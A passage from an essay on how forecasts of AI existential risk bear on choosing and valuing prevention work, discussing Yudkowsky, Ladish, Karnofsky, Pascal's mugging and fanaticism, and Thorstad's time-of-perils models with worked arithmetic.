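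The forecast does not affect the choice between two projects that both multiply the odds of success. Suppose one multiplies them by 1.5 and the other by 1.2. If the chance of success starts at 50%, the projects raise it to 60% and 54.5%. If it starts at 1%, they raise it to 1.49% and 1.20%. The first project is better from any starting point, so two donors with very different estimates of p(doom) should agree on which to fund first and disagree only about how much to give.

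All this assumes that the logistic curve describes the problem, and nobody has measured whether it does. The best argument for something like it is that effort decides the outcome only in close calls, and close calls are more common when success and failure are about equally likely. But the answer is very different if making AI safe might take anything from a thousand researcher-years to a billion, with each tenfold range in between equally likely. Then each tenfold increase in effort adds 16.7 percentage points to the chance of success, whether the field has barely started or has nearly finished. The first increase takes 9,000 researcher-years and the last takes 900 million. On that assumption, an extra researcher-year helps most when success looks least likely, so a person should join a young field with poor prospects.

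### Easy, medium and hard worlds

Most projects help more in some circumstances than in others. A treaty matters most if nobody can make superintelligence safe in time, and careful engineering at AI companies matters most if they nearly can. Suppose there are three possibilities. In an easy world humanity survives with 80% probability without further effort, in a medium world with 30%, and in a hard world with 1%. Three projects would add these percentage points:

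| Project | Easy world | Medium world | Hard world |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better safety practice at AI companies | 10 | 1 | 0 |
| New alignment research | 2 | 8 | 0 |
| A treaty to halt development | 1 | 3 | 6 |

Clara, David and Ewa accept every number in that table but disagree about how likely each world is. They each value a project by multiplying its gain in each world by their credence in that world and adding the results.

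| | Clara | David | Ewa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credence in easy / medium / hard | 70% / 25% / 5% | 20% / 60% / 20% | 5% / 15% / 80% |
| Resulting chance of survival | 63.6% | 34.2% | 9.3% |
| Gain from better safety practice | 7.3 | 2.6 | 0.7 |
| Gain from new research | 3.4 | 5.2 | 1.3 |
| Gain from a treaty | 1.8 | 3.2 | 5.3 |

Clara should work on company practice, David on research and Ewa on a treaty. The best project for each depends on their forecast, but the forecast alone doesn't determine how much effort is worth making, since Ewa can gain slightly more than David despite her far grimmer outlook. The clearest case against commitments that no forecast can alter is that a pessimist may stay in a project that suits a more hopeful forecast. If David came to share Ewa's view but stayed in research out of loyalty, his expected contribution would fall from 5.2 points to 1.3, and he could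 recover the whole loss by switching to treaty work.

Now suppose Ewa moves half of her credence in each of the three worlds to a fourth world, in which everybody dies whatever anyone does. All three of her totals halve, and the treaty is still best by the same ratio. A planner can therefore set aside worlds in which none of the available projects would make a difference.

It doesn't follow from this that a researcher who believes what Ewa believes should plan as if she lived in the medium world, though people easily draw that conclusion because her research can work only there. Planning that way ignores the hard world, which she thinks is much likelier and where her choice matters a great deal, because she could spend her time on the treaty instead.

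### Log-odds as a goal

On 1 April 2022 Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, published the post usually known as "Death With Dignity". He wrote that humanity was not going to solve the alignment problem and would not even try very hard. He observed that people may struggle to stay motivated when survival is so unlikely that double the chance still rounds to 0%. He therefore suggested that they aim to help humanity die with slightly more dignity, which he defined as the log-odds of survival. A project that doubles the odds adds one bit of dignity.

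Yudkowsky meant most of this, despite the date. He later endorsed a colleague's explanation that only the title and the last answer were jokes, and that MIRI had not given up on reducing the risk. He also did not mean that people should accept their deaths gracefully, although the phrase suggests this. He dismissed that reading by asking how it would improve the odds.

The new goal is meant to be attainable. *MIRI's "Death with Dignity" in 60 seconds* describes three ways out of the paralysis that poor odds can cause. People can change their psychology so that low odds no longer discourage them, which would be ideal but is very hard. They can change their beliefs by persuading themselves that some plan is likely to work. Or they can change their goal to one they can make progress on. Changing beliefs is riskier than changing goals because beliefs depend on one another. A researcher who convinces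 herself that her plan will succeed may then misjudge how much time is left and whose help she needs. If she counts bits instead, she can keep an accurate picture of the world and still see progress after a good week.

Log-odds also rank projects correctly when each project multiplies the odds by a fixed amount. Multiplying the odds by 1.5 adds 0.58 bits and multiplying them by 1.2 adds 0.26, whatever the starting odds. But the measure can mislead anyone who averages bits over possible outcomes. Suppose the chance of survival is 1%. A safe project is certain to double the odds, while a risky one has a 10% chance of raising survival to 50% and otherwise does nothing. The safe project adds one bit. The risky one adds 6.6 bits if it works, or 0.66 on average, so it looks worse even though it gives humanity a 5.9% chance of survival, compared with 1.98% for the safe project. Calculating the overall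 probability first and then converting it to log-odds avoids this error and gives the risky project 2.6 bits. Someone who measured dignity by averaging bits would pass over the long-shot breakthroughs that matter most when prospects are poor.

A bit, meaning a doubling of the odds of survival, is a bad guide to how hard to work, because one bit adds only 0.98 percentage points to the probability at 1% but 16.7 at 50%. Yudkowsky seems to have understood this about his own life. He wrote that he fought hardest when survival looked closer to 50%, where the curve of probability against log-odds was steeper, and that he borrowed against his future to do it and partly burned himself out. By 2022 he was taking some time off and trying a little less hard. If he had cared only about bits, he would have had no reason to ease off. He used log-odds to stay motivated and the slope of the curve to decide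 how hard to work.

This is a sensible way to allocate effort over a career, if a person can tell when the curve is steep. That is harder to judge for a field than for a card game, because the field's odds aren't known. The approach also ignores the possibility that an hour of work may change the odds more once politicians have begun to listen than it did years earlier.

### Assuming that the plan will work

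The post's other main argument is against a kind of reasoning that becomes more tempting as people grow more pessimistic. Someone with a clever scheme reasons that if it can't work, everyone is dead anyway, so she may as well act as if it will. Yudkowsky accepted that this sounds like expected-utility reasoning but denied that it is.

One of his reasons is that people don't stop at a single assumption. Each time they meet an unpleasant fact, they say that if it is true they are doomed, and so they assume it is false. Suppose a researcher assumes that present training methods will scale safely, that the leading company will wait for her results, that its rivals will wait too, that the tests will catch any deception, and that no government will interfere. She would privately give each of these a 20% chance. If they are independent, the chance that all five hold is

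0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.00032,

or 0.032%, about one in 3,100. Her plans now fit a world that almost certainly does not exist, although at no point did she accept anything less likely than one in five. The calculation is too harsh if the assumptions tend to hold together. For example, a company might be more willing to wait once its rivals have agreed to. But she could find that out only by writing the assumptions down and estimating them, and Yudkowsky's complaint is that people who reason this way usually don't notice how many they have made.

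He also argued that plans for making advanced AI safe fail more often than they seem likely to, as new rockets do. He guessed that a plan that seemed certain to him would work perhaps half the time, and that a plan that seemed 40% likely to its inventor had no chance. No record of past plans supports these figures. Taken literally, the second would mean that nearly all research has no chance of success, since few honest researchers give their own approach even 40%. Yet Yudkowsky praised work on reading the internal states of AI systems, which he expected to fail, because it left humanity a little better prepared. So his guess makes more sense as a warning against relying on a single approach than as a rule about what to try.

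His most interesting argument is about where the remaining hope lies. In worlds where humanity survives, he thought, people had gone on facing their bad prospects and improving them where they could, until something turned out to be easier than they had believed and they were in a position to use it. A calculation with made-up numbers supports him. Suppose a researcher's model of AI gives humanity a 0.1% chance, but she allows a 10% chance that the model is badly wrong, and thinks survival would then be 30% likely. Her overall figure is

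0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1 × 30% = 3.09%,

and all but 0.09 points of it come from the possibility that she is mistaken. She doesn't know what the mistake is, so she can't bet on it directly. She can build things that would be useful whatever it turned out to be, such as a trustworthy team able to run large experiments, or a reputation for telling the truth about the odds. Yudkowsky cautioned that errors more often make a hard engineering problem worse than better. For somebody who already puts survival near zero, though, there is very little room for it to get worse.

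### Playing to one's outs

Ladish (2022), in *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs*, accepted the log-odds strategy but objected to its name. When he searched for "dying with dignity", the first results were about terminally ill patients choosing to end their lives, which he found depressing. He preferred "play to your outs", an expression from the card game Magic: The Gathering. When a player is far behind, trying to keep her losses small usually just means losing slowly. She does better to work out which cards could still win her the game, called her outs, and play as if one of them were coming.

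This is right in a card game. Suppose 40 cards remain and two of them would win, so the player has a 5% chance on the next draw. If she would have lost anyway, she loses nothing by making a sacrifice that ruins her position when she draws one of the other 38. She doesn't have to believe that a winning card is coming. Ladish thinks people can take the same attitude towards AI, hoping for a good future while admitting that they probably won't get one.

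The expression comes close to the reasoning that Yudkowsky warned against, and Ladish tried to separate the two. He expects any successful plan to need several things to go right, and he thinks it legitimate to work on one of them even if the others seem unlikely. The arithmetic supports this. If a plan needs five steps that each have a 20% chance, doubling the chance of one step doubles the whole plan's chance from 0.032% to 0.064%. On Gowers's count, that gain would be worth over two and a half million expected lives, and a person working on the step can compare it with what the same work would achieve in another plan. She goes wrong only if she assumes the other four steps will succeed and counts her gain as 20 percentage points.

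The most serious objection came from a commenter on Ladish's essay, who argued that a Magic player knows her outs and nobody working on AI does. People can only play to the outs they have thought of, and they may destroy others in the process. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an aggressive campaign raises the chance of the one route to survival its leaders can see from 3% to 5%, but makes enemies, which cuts the chance of a route they haven't noticed from 4% to 1%. The leaders would see a gain of two percentage points, but humanity's total chance would have fallen from 7% to 6%. Another commenter pointed out that one out is always the possibility that things are less bad than they look. If so, a person who had made desperate sacrifices would have done worse than one who had simply played well.

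The same discussion raised a problem of scale. A single player follows one plan, but a hundred people playing to different outs without shared leadership may work against each other. Despite his title, Ladish conceded that he did not currently know of any outs and was working on things that one might require. He also thought that too few people were trying to make good plans, and reported that a leading alignment researcher had lost motivation after hearing so often from Yudkowsky that every plan would fail. This is a single case, but the talk of dignity was supposed to prevent this kind of damage.

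The two men ended up giving nearly the same practical advice: make honest forecasts, prepare generally, and avoid violent or reckless schemes, which they thought would fail anyway. Playing to one's outs works better the more a person knows about which paths to success remain, and in this field people know little about them. The term "dignity" usefully suggests caution, while "outs" emphasizes trying to win. A person could reasonably use whichever keeps her working.

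### Doubting that the odds are so bad

Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded GiveWell, rejected the premise. In *Success without dignity*, he gave humanity a better than 10% chance of avoiding AI takeover even if the groups concerned about it do not grow and make no surprising discoveries.

His argument has two stages. First, it might be easy to make AI systems of roughly human ability do what their developers intend. Developers could train some systems to point out dangers in others, attack their own models to expose bad behaviour, and check internal states for signs of dishonesty. He thought it plausible that these simple measures would be enough at that level, and equally plausible that the problem would be extremely hard. Second, if the measures did work, safe systems could greatly outnumber dangerous ones. People could then use the safe systems to do alignment research, find and fix security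 holes, or produce a demonstration of danger that persuaded governments to act.

Karnofsky also wrote that successful human efforts look like "dumpster fires" from close up, and gave the eradication of smallpox as an example. So Yudkowsky's account of careless companies and ignored warnings may be accurate without implying extinction, because flawed precautions can still give some protection.

The main replies are that AI might go quickly from human-level ability to far beyond it, that even human-level systems might have dangerous aims, and that a few hostile systems might do irreparable damage however many safe ones there were. Karnofsky gave each of these less than a 50% chance. But if three independent objections each have a 40% chance of being right, there is only a 22% chance that all three are wrong, so this defence is weaker than it sounds. Part of it is also out of date. He took comfort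 from how little reinforcement learning, which rewards a system for its results and can reward deception too, the leading models of the time had received, but that has since changed, as he guessed it would.

Still, his dissent affects what a pessimist should do, even one who thinks he is probably wrong. At a 10% chance of survival the slope of the logistic curve is 0.09, and at 0.1% it is 0.001. Someone who is 90% sure of the lower figure and gives Karnofsky's a 10% chance should expect a slope of

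0.9 × 0.001 + 0.1 × 0.09 = 0.0099,

about ten times what the lower figure alone would give. Nine-tenths of the value of her work comes from the possibility that he is right. She isn't assuming that he is, because she has already weighted that possibility at one in ten.

Karnofsky also argued that people who think only a miracle can help tend to value nothing except buying time and finding brilliant researchers. If the outcome could go many ways, then safety standards, security, clear public explanation and good relations with regulators all improve the odds. He suspected that some people prefer the first view because they dislike that kind of work. This suspicion is unkind and hard to test, but someone whose forecast implies that she should do exactly the work she enjoys has some reason to check the forecast again.

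### Tiny chances of enormous value

When the chance of success is small enough, Δp × V is large only because V is enormous. Anyone who relies on the same arithmetic would then have to accept some very foolish bargains. Philosophers call the view that any chance of a good outcome, however tiny, is better than a modest certain benefit if the outcome is good enough "fanaticism".

In *Pascal's mugging*, Bostrom (2009) turned the problem into a dialogue and credited Yudkowsky with naming it. A mugger who has forgotten his gun asks Blaise Pascal for his wallet. He claims to have magical powers and offers to repay Pascal in happy days of life. Pascal gives one chance in 10 quadrillion that the man has such powers and will keep any promise he makes with them. Pascal values his wallet at one happy day, and the mugger promises him 1,000 quadrillion. The expected return is 100 happy days in exchange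 for one, so Pascal, who always maximises expected value, hands over the wallet.

Pascal might have escaped by lowering his credence as the promises grew. He does this earlier in the dialogue, when the mugger offers only money, but once the mugger offers magic, he assigns a single probability to every promise, however generous. If his credence fell tenfold whenever the promise grew tenfold, no promise could tempt him. That protects people from muggers but not from all such arguments, because some enormous stakes come from counting the people affected rather than from anyone's promise. Including future generations in V, for example, would make it vastly larger. The mugger in *Pascal’s Mugger Strikes Again* uses stakes of this kind to ask for a pint of beer, replacing the magic with plausible facts about humanity's long-term future and the minute chance that an everyday act will affect it.

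Critics sometimes say that supporters of existential-risk work have fallen for the same trick. The EA Forum's *Pascal's mugging* entry replies that the case for such work resembles the case for voting, which people accept although one vote almost never decides an election. The comparison is fair when many small contributions add up to a substantial change. If 10,000 people each raise the chance of survival by a thousandth of a percentage point, together they raise it by ten points. By contrast, if 10,000 Pascals each gave a wallet to a different mugger, the chance that any of them would profit would still be only about one in a trillion. Samin's work can meet this condition, because he thinks a successful campaign could make a large difference. The condition is much harder to meet for someone who believes that everything the whole field can do will raise the chance of survival from 0.01%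 to 0.02%.

Wilkinson defends fanaticism in full. In his test case, someone can give $2,000 to one of two causes. Bednets would certainly prevent one death, while speculative physics research has a minuscule chance, perhaps one in 10^100, of leading to infinitely many happy lives. Choosing the physics seems absurd to most people, including him. But he thinks intuitions about small probabilities deserve little trust, citing a study in which mock jurors were as likely to convict on fingerprint evidence with a false-positive rate of 1 in 100 as on evidence with a rate of 1 in a million. Anyone who treats a 1% chance of survival as hopeless may be making the same mistake.

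Wilkinson's simplest positive argument uses a series of small steps. Saving ten billion lives with probability 0.999999 seems better than saving one life for certain. Saving a vastly larger number, with the probability multiplied by 0.999999 again, seems better still. Each step slightly lowers the probability and vastly increases the value, but after about 14 million steps the chance of saving anyone is below one in a million. Anyone who accepts every step has therefore accepted fanaticism. Wilkinson admits that a critic could reject one of the steps and might consider that a minor drawback.

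He therefore also argues that a person who refuses is committed to one of two things. Her ranking of two gambles may change when every value in them is multiplied by the same number, which seems arbitrary if each additional life matters equally. If it doesn't change, then for some pair of almost identical probabilities, she must prefer a trivial benefit at the slightly higher probability to an astronomical benefit at the slightly lower one.

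His strangest argument concerns ancient Egypt. Adding the right kind of uncertainty about how much good happened there to both options can give the risky one at least as high a chance of reaching every level of total value, and a higher chance of reaching some. Almost everyone accepts that this would make it the better option. So a person who rejects fanaticism may find that her choice between charities depends on her beliefs about ancient Egypt, which neither charity can affect. She also knows in advance that if she learned everything about the period, she would go back to the safe option whatever she had learned. Wilkinson concludes that rejecting fanaticism has worse implications than accepting it. But the general principles behind these last arguments also contradict fanaticism, so its defenders have to rely on narrower versions of them.

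Tarsney (2026), in *Small Probabilities and High Stakes*, finds serious problems with both fanaticism and its opposite. If a fanatic plays a game with infinite expected value and no upper limit on its possible prizes, then whatever she wins, she would rather pay a fee and play again. She will therefore always trade away her prize, and would have done better to keep it. An opponent of fanaticism who always prefers a sure benefit to a sufficiently small shift in probability, whatever the stakes, can make a long series of exchanges, each of which she considers an improvement, and end up with the gamble she started from. Tarsney concludes that reason permits a range of attitudes between these extremes.

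One compromise he discusses is a rule that ignores the best and worst outcomes of any gamble up to some small total probability, such as 0.01%. The rule would let Pascal refuse his mugger, but it would not give most people who work on existential risk a reason to stop. If the chance of survival is 20%, raising it by a thousandth of a percentage point counts in full, because the rule ignores improbable outcomes, not small changes in the probability of likelier ones. If the chance is 0.004%, even doubling it counts for nothing. Samin can therefore go on lobbying without taking a side in the dispute over fanaticism, but someone who is 99.996% sure of doom has to take one before she can say whether her work is worth doing.

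## Whether high risk raises or lowers the value of prevention

The formula Δp × V treats V, the value of survival, as fixed. That is reasonable if V counts only people alive now. If it includes future generations, V depends on how long humanity lasts after the present danger, and someone who thinks this century is very dangerous may think the same of the next one. In *High risk, low reward* (2023), the philosopher David Thorstad argues that higher risk therefore often makes prevention less valuable. Many people accept what he calls existential risk pessimism, the view that the risk this century is very high, for example 20%, and also believe that reducing the risk has astronomical value, far beyond that of relieving poverty. They assume that higher risk makes prevention more valuable.

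### The simple model

Thorstad starts from a model by another philosopher, Toby Ord. Each century that humanity survives is worth v, each carries the same risk r of extinction, and nothing has any value after extinction. The chance of surviving one century is 1 − r, the chance of surviving two is (1 − r)², and so on. The expected value of the future is therefore

v × [(1 − r) + (1 − r)² + (1 − r)³ + …] = v(1 − r)/r,

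because a series x + x² + x³ + … adds up to x/(1 − x) when x is between 0 and 1. At a risk of 20% the future is worth 0.8/0.2 = 4 centuries. At 0.1% it is worth 0.999/0.001 = 999.

Now suppose somebody cuts this century's risk by a fraction f and leaves later risks alone. The chance of surviving the century rises by f × r. If humanity survives, it gets this century, worth v, and then faces the same prospects as before, worth v(1 − r)/r. Together these come to v/r, so the gain is

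f × r × v/r = f × v.

The level of risk doesn't change the value of reducing it by a given fraction. A pessimist has more risk to remove, but on her forecast survival is worth proportionally less. Cutting the risk by a tenth is worth a tenth of a century whether it falls from 20% to 18% or from 0.2% to 0.18%. Even eliminating this century's risk is worth only one century.

A higher risk makes prevention less valuable if the measure lowers the risk by a fixed number of percentage points. Gowers's reduction of a tenth of a point is worth 0.001 × v/r, which is half a year of human life at a risk of 20% and fifty years at 0.2%. It makes sense to measure the reduction in points when a measure removes a particular danger, and as a fraction of the risk when it stops a certain share of all attacks.

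Half a year of everybody's life is still a lot. With eight billion people, cutting this century's risk by a thousandth would be worth about 800 million years of human life. But cutting it by a trillionth would be worth less than ten months of one person's life, and Thorstad thinks lifting several people out of poverty may be better than that. In this model, people can't justify such a tiny reduction by multiplying it by the value of an enormous future, as some expected to.

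### Letting the future grow

It is unrealistic to give every century the same value, since later ones may have more people living longer and better lives. Thorstad therefore also lets the value of the nth century grow in proportion to n, n² or n³. Cubic growth might describe a civilisation spreading through space in all directions. A 10% cut in this century's risk is then worth the following number of present-day centuries:

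| Growth in value | 20% risk per century | 2% risk | 0.2% risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Linear | 0.5 | 5 | 50 |
| Quadratic | 4.5 | 495 | 49,950 |
| Cubic | 60.5 | 73,505 | about 75 million |

Growth makes prevention more valuable at every level of risk, but it adds the least value when risk is high. The largest gains come late, and at a risk of 20% per century humanity has only about one chance in 70,000 of surviving fifty centuries. Under quadratic growth, raising the risk from 0.2% to 20% per century divides the value of the same fractional cut in risk by about 11,000.

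Longer-lasting reductions in risk do not support the pessimist's case for prevention either. If every century has the same value and the starting risk is 20% per century, cutting the risk by a tenth in every century is worth only five-ninths of a century, and cutting it by nine-tenths is worth 45 centuries.

Thorstad's result is about how much a reduction in existential risk is worth once somebody has achieved it, and it would hold regardless of how hopeful people were. Readers of Vanderbilt University's *Vanderbilt philosopher says optimism about existential risk is central to reducing it* (2023) could instead take from its title that hopeful people are better at preventing extinction.

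### A short dangerous period

These results depend largely on the assumption that the risk stays high. The estimates that pessimists cite don't support that assumption, because they only cover the period to 2100. Ord's estimate is one in six, and the median among participants at a 2008 Oxford conference was 19%. Ord, and the astronomer Carl Sagan before him, thought that humanity had become powerful faster than it had become wise, and could be fairly safe once its wisdom caught up. This is the time of perils hypothesis, according to which existential risk is high now but will soon fall to a very low level and stay there.

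Suppose the risk is r for N centuries, counting this one, and q in every century after that. Cutting this century's risk by a fraction f is then worth

f × v × [1 − (1 − r)^N] + f × r × (1 − r)^(N − 1) × v(1 − q)/q.

The part before the plus sign covers the dangerous centuries and is never more than f × v. The rest is the value of a better chance of reaching safety, which is the extra chance of surviving this century times the chance of surviving the remaining dangerous ones times the value of the safe future. If the risk is 20% per century for two centuries and 0.1% afterwards, cutting this century's risk by 10% is worth about 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.8 × 999 = 16 centuries, or 160 times as much as in the simple model.

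Thorstad's figures for the same 10% cut, again in centuries and starting from 20% risk, show how quickly this advantage can disappear:

| Later risk per century | 2 dangerous centuries | 5 | 10 | 20 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 0.1% | 16 | 8.3 | 2.8 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 0.01% | 160 | 82 | 26.9 | 3.0 | 0.1 |

He compares two people who each have a 20% chance of dying every day, one for a weekend and the other for a year. The first has a 64% chance of a long life afterwards and should spend heavily on staying alive. The second has less than one chance in 10^35 of surviving the year, and would do better to enjoy the time left.

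The formula also shows when a higher risk makes prevention more valuable. The chance of reaching safety contributes r × (1 − r)^(N − 1), which increases with r until r reaches 1/N and then decreases. If the danger lasts one century, a higher risk always makes the same fractional cut worth more. If it lasts two, this is true up to a risk of 50% per century, and if it lasts ten, only up to 10%. With a later risk of 0.1%, a 10% cut is worth about 80 centuries at Samin's 80% and 20 centuries at a risk of 20% if the danger ends with this century. If the danger lasts three centuries, the same cut is worth 3.3 centuries at 80% and 12.8 at 20%. So two people with the same p(doom) for this century can disagree about whether it strengthens the case for prevention if their forecasts for the next century differ.

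### Thorstad's doubts

The usual reason for pessimism is that people have invented technologies that could destroy humanity. Thorstad observes that future technologies will probably be even more powerful, so the same reasoning suggests that the risk will rise. Anyone who expects it to fall needs to explain how people will soon learn to manage the danger.

He finds the appeal to wisdom too vague to do this. Ord hopes that humanity will develop virtues such as patience and unity. But several countries already contain at least 5% of the world's population, so uniting humanity would multiply the number of people their governments care about by at most twenty. Cutting risk from 20% to 0.1% is a 200-fold reduction, and the most valuable versions of the hypothesis require a far larger one.

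Thorstad takes an economic argument by Leopold Aschenbrenner more seriously. In Aschenbrenner's model, people divide their labour between consumer goods and safety. As they get richer, extra consumption adds less to their lives and they have more to lose, so they move labour into safety. If safety work is effective enough, the risk rises for a while and then falls exponentially towards zero. Thorstad objects that the worst risks come from new technology rather than consumption, and that safety technology can itself be dangerous. For example, a system for deflecting asteroids away from Earth could also deflect them towards it. The model also relies on the assumption that societies spend the best possible amount on safety, whereas each country would prefer the others to pay.

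Settling other planets would protect humanity from asteroids and supervolcanoes, which are very unlikely to strike two planets in quick succession. But Ord puts all natural risks together at one in 10,000 over the next century, a tiny part of his one in six estimate for total existential risk. Thorstad doubts that a superintelligence in control of Earth would find itself "stymied by a few stubborn Martian colonists". Rendall (2024), in *Space settlement and the time of perils*, is more hopeful that settlement could make enough difference. If five self-sufficient settlements each faced an independent 20% risk per century, the chance of losing all five in the same century would be 0.032%. The risks might not be independent, though. A war on Earth might not reach Mars, but a hostile AI or a group that wanted to kill everybody would have no reason to spare it.

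### Is a small chance enough?

These objections cast doubt on the hypothesis but do not refute it. Thorstad (2022) called it "probably false" in *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, while the later published paper finds the arguments for it inconclusive. Chappell (2025) replies in *Rule High Stakes In, Not Out* that neither verdict shows that the stakes are low, because even a 1% chance of extremely high stakes makes the expected stakes high.

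The arithmetic supports Chappell. Suppose the danger lasts two centuries and the risk then falls from 20% to 0.0002%. Cutting this century's risk by 10% would be worth about 8,000 centuries. Someone who gives this scenario a 1% chance and the simple model a 99% chance should value the cut at about 80 centuries, 800 times its value under the simple model alone. In an online exchange about his work, Thorstad accepted that even a one-in-a-million chance of a strong time of perils would restore astronomical value on many assumptions. Those assumptions must include growth or an even larger fall in risk, since a millionth of 8,000 centuries is less than a year.

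In *The nontrivial probability gambit* (2025), Thorstad argues that nobody is entitled to give the time of perils a 1% probability without an argument. The strongest versions of the hypothesis claim that risk is very high now, will fall by four or five orders of magnitude within a few centuries, and will then stay low without exception for perhaps a million or a billion years. Thorstad adds that anyone can invent other stories with enormous stakes, such as a future in which everybody is tied up and forced to listen to Christmas carols forever. He would give that story a probability below 10^−100. Chappell responded that he had been explaining how expected value works, that his 1% was only illustrative, and that he found the carol story far less credible than the time of perils.

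The value of a safe future depends heavily on the risk staying low without exception. If the risk falls to 0.01% but returns to 20% for one century in every ten, the future is worth about 49 centuries, compared with 9,999 if the risk stays at 0.01%. Thorstad thinks this kind of relapse is more plausible than permanent safety, because people will keep inventing weapons and choosing irresponsible leaders.

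On the other hand, risk could fall gradually. A commenter on *Rule high stakes in, not out* noted that the future can remain enormously valuable if the risk in the nth century is proportional to 1/n. Suppose it is 20% this century, 10% in the next, 6.7% in the one after, and so on. Humanity could then expect to survive for about 1,700 centuries of the next million years, and a 10% cut in this century's risk would be worth about 42 centuries. The danger never ends entirely on this path, which seems a less extravagant assumption than a drop of five orders of magnitude.

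Chappell is right that "inconclusive" is a poor reason to ignore the hypothesis, and Thorstad is right that the answer then depends on a number for which there is little evidence. Thorstad wants to reduce the estimated value of work on the far future by a few orders of magnitude at a time, for doubts about the time of perils, about the right moral theory and about whether the future will be good. He does not expect any one objection to defeat the case for putting the far future first. If someone believes that the best work on the far future is 10^15 times better than anything else, a credence of 10^−5 in the time of perils still leaves a factor of 10^10. Her conclusion would hold after several such reductions, but not after an unlimited number.

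Averaging over uncertain risks can also mislead. Suppose the risk is equally likely to be 20% a century for ever or 0.1% a century for ever. Cutting this century's risk by a tenth removes two percentage points in the dangerous case and a hundredth of a point in the safe one, about one point on average. Surviving this century is worth 5 centuries in the dangerous case and 1,000 in the safe one, about 500 on average. Multiplying these averages gives roughly 5 centuries, but the cut is worth only 0.1 centuries in either case. The multiplication wrongly combines the high risk of one world with the long future of the other. In a real time of perils, the same world would have both, which is why the hypothesis is so important to pessimists.

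### A danger that comes once

Thorstad sets aside the argument that matters most to many pessimists today, which is that AI might itself end the dangerous period. People who hope for this think well-aligned AI could detect new pathogens, enforce arms treaties for an extremely long time and stop hostile AI systems. They also think that building the first superintelligence, unlike living with nuclear weapons, is a transition humanity makes only once. If it goes well, any later hostile system will face a friendly one with a head start. On this view, a p(doom) of 80% for the transition implies nothing about the risk in the following century.

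This is the best reply to Thorstad, since it explains why the risk might be very high now and very low soon after. But it is still a forecast about technology nobody has built. The invention of nuclear weapons was also a transition, and the risk it created has lasted ever since. If aligned AI reduced existential risk to 1% per century and no further, humanity could expect about 99 more centuries, which is long compared with recorded history but hardly astronomical.

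The argument also affects what pessimists should want from a treaty. If people learned how to build superintelligence safely within a few decades, the halt Samin hopes for would carry humanity through the time of perils. If the halt had to last ten centuries, with a 20% chance of disaster in each, a 10% cut in this century's risk would be worth 2.8 centuries, compared with 16 if the danger lasted only two. A campaigner who appeals to the far future therefore needs some idea of what would end the halt, as well as how to begin it.

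### Shorter effects and many possible futures

A century is too coarse a unit for a field in which people argue about the next five years. Muñoz Morán's *The Value of Existential Risk Mitigation*, a report for the research organisation Rethink Priorities, rebuilds the model in years and lets the effect of an action last for any length of time. In one example, the risk is 0.2229% a year for a century, or 20% in total, and 0.01% a year after that. Halving the risk for the first five years raises the chance of survival by about 0.56 percentage points. Over a 10,000-year horizon, the future after those five years is worth a little over 5,100 years, so the action gains 28.6 years.

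Muñoz Morán then compares twenty combinations of risk and growth. For an action that cuts the risk by one part in 10,000 for five years, the gains include the following, in years of life for the whole present-day world:

| Risk over time | Constant value | Quadratic growth | Cubic growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 0.0005 | 0.025 | 0.34 |
| One dangerous period | 0.0089 | 182 | 54,600 |
| Two dangerous periods | 0.0073 | 147 | 44,100 |
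| Gradual decline | 0.0005 | 0.033 | 0.56 |

The smallest of these is about four hours. A time of perils makes the action 18 times as valuable as constant risk does if value stays constant, and about 160,000 times as valuable if value grows cubically. Most of the astronomical value therefore comes from combining safety with rapid growth, and a pessimist needs to defend both. A second dangerous period reduces the action's value by only slightly under a fifth, which weakens Thorstad's point about relapses if they are few and far apart. The gradual decline in risk in these simulations hardly raises the value, so how fast the risk falls and where it levels off matter a good deal.

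The longer an action's effect on risk lasts, the more the action is worth, but each added year adds less. If risk and value stay constant, extending the effect from one year to five makes it five times as valuable, while extending it from 500 years to 2,000 raises its value by less than half. Muñoz Morán suspects that few actions would lower the risk for more than fifty years. A law restricting the computing power available for AI might not outlast the next election, and even if it did, somebody else might have passed a similar law a few years later without it.

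### Survival or a better future

All these models take the quality of the future as given and estimate how long it will last. The essay series *Better Futures* (2025), led by the philosopher William MacAskill at the research organisation Forethought, considers whether some of the effort devoted to survival should go to improving that quality instead. Let S be the chance that humanity survives the present danger, and F the share of the best achievable future's value that survivors would realise. The expected value is S × F. Guaranteeing survival would add (1 − S) × F, and guaranteeing the best future for any survivors would add S × (1 − F). Guaranteeing survival therefore adds more exactly when S is smaller than F.

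Suppose survivors would achieve only a tenth of the best future's value. At an 80% chance of survival, guaranteeing survival adds 2 percentage points of that value and guaranteeing quality adds 72. At Samin's 20%, the gains are 8 and 18. At 5%, they are 9.5 and 4.5, so guaranteeing survival adds more. MacAskill thinks humanity is much closer to the maximum on survival than on quality, so he favours more work on quality. Someone with a much grimmer forecast can accept his reasoning and favour more work on survival instead.

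In this comparison, high risk this century strengthens the case for prevention over improving the quality of the future. High risk in later centuries does not, because it shortens the future whichever of the two people have chosen. The comparison also leaves out how hard each job is. Nobody has a reliable estimate of F, and a researcher who knows how to secure computer systems may not know how to improve civilisation in the year 3000.

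### People alive now

A pessimist who appeals to future generations has to forecast the risk in later centuries as well as in this one. If she expects it to stay high, she has less reason to put future people's interests first, and Thorstad thinks she may do more good by helping people who are alive today. She might still do that by working to prevent extinction. Thorstad grants that some of this work may be cost-effective for its benefits to living people alone. His models do little to weaken that argument, and they don't affect van der Lugt's appeal to duty.

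Gowers's estimate of eight million lives was of this kind. GiveWell's figure for saving a child from malaria is $3,710, so saving eight million children would cost roughly $30 billion. If the institute could cut the risk by a tenth of a percentage point for less than that, it would save lives for less money, even if humanity had no future beyond the people now living.

Other estimates are less favourable. Thorstad quotes MacAskill and the philosopher Hilary Greaves, who suggest that $1 billion of carefully targeted spending has at least a 1 in 100,000 chance of averting an AI catastrophe. At that lower bound, the money would save an expected 80,000 people alive today, at $12,500 each, and malaria prevention would be more than three times as cost-effective. The two would be equally cost-effective if the chance were about 1 in 30,000.

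## Forecasts that change the outcome they predict

Thorstad's models take the risk in each century as given and estimate the value of reducing it. That works for asteroids, which don't respond to predictions. But the risk from AI depends largely on what companies and governments do, and they decide partly by guessing what the others will do. A forecast that they hear and believe can therefore help cause the outcome it predicts.

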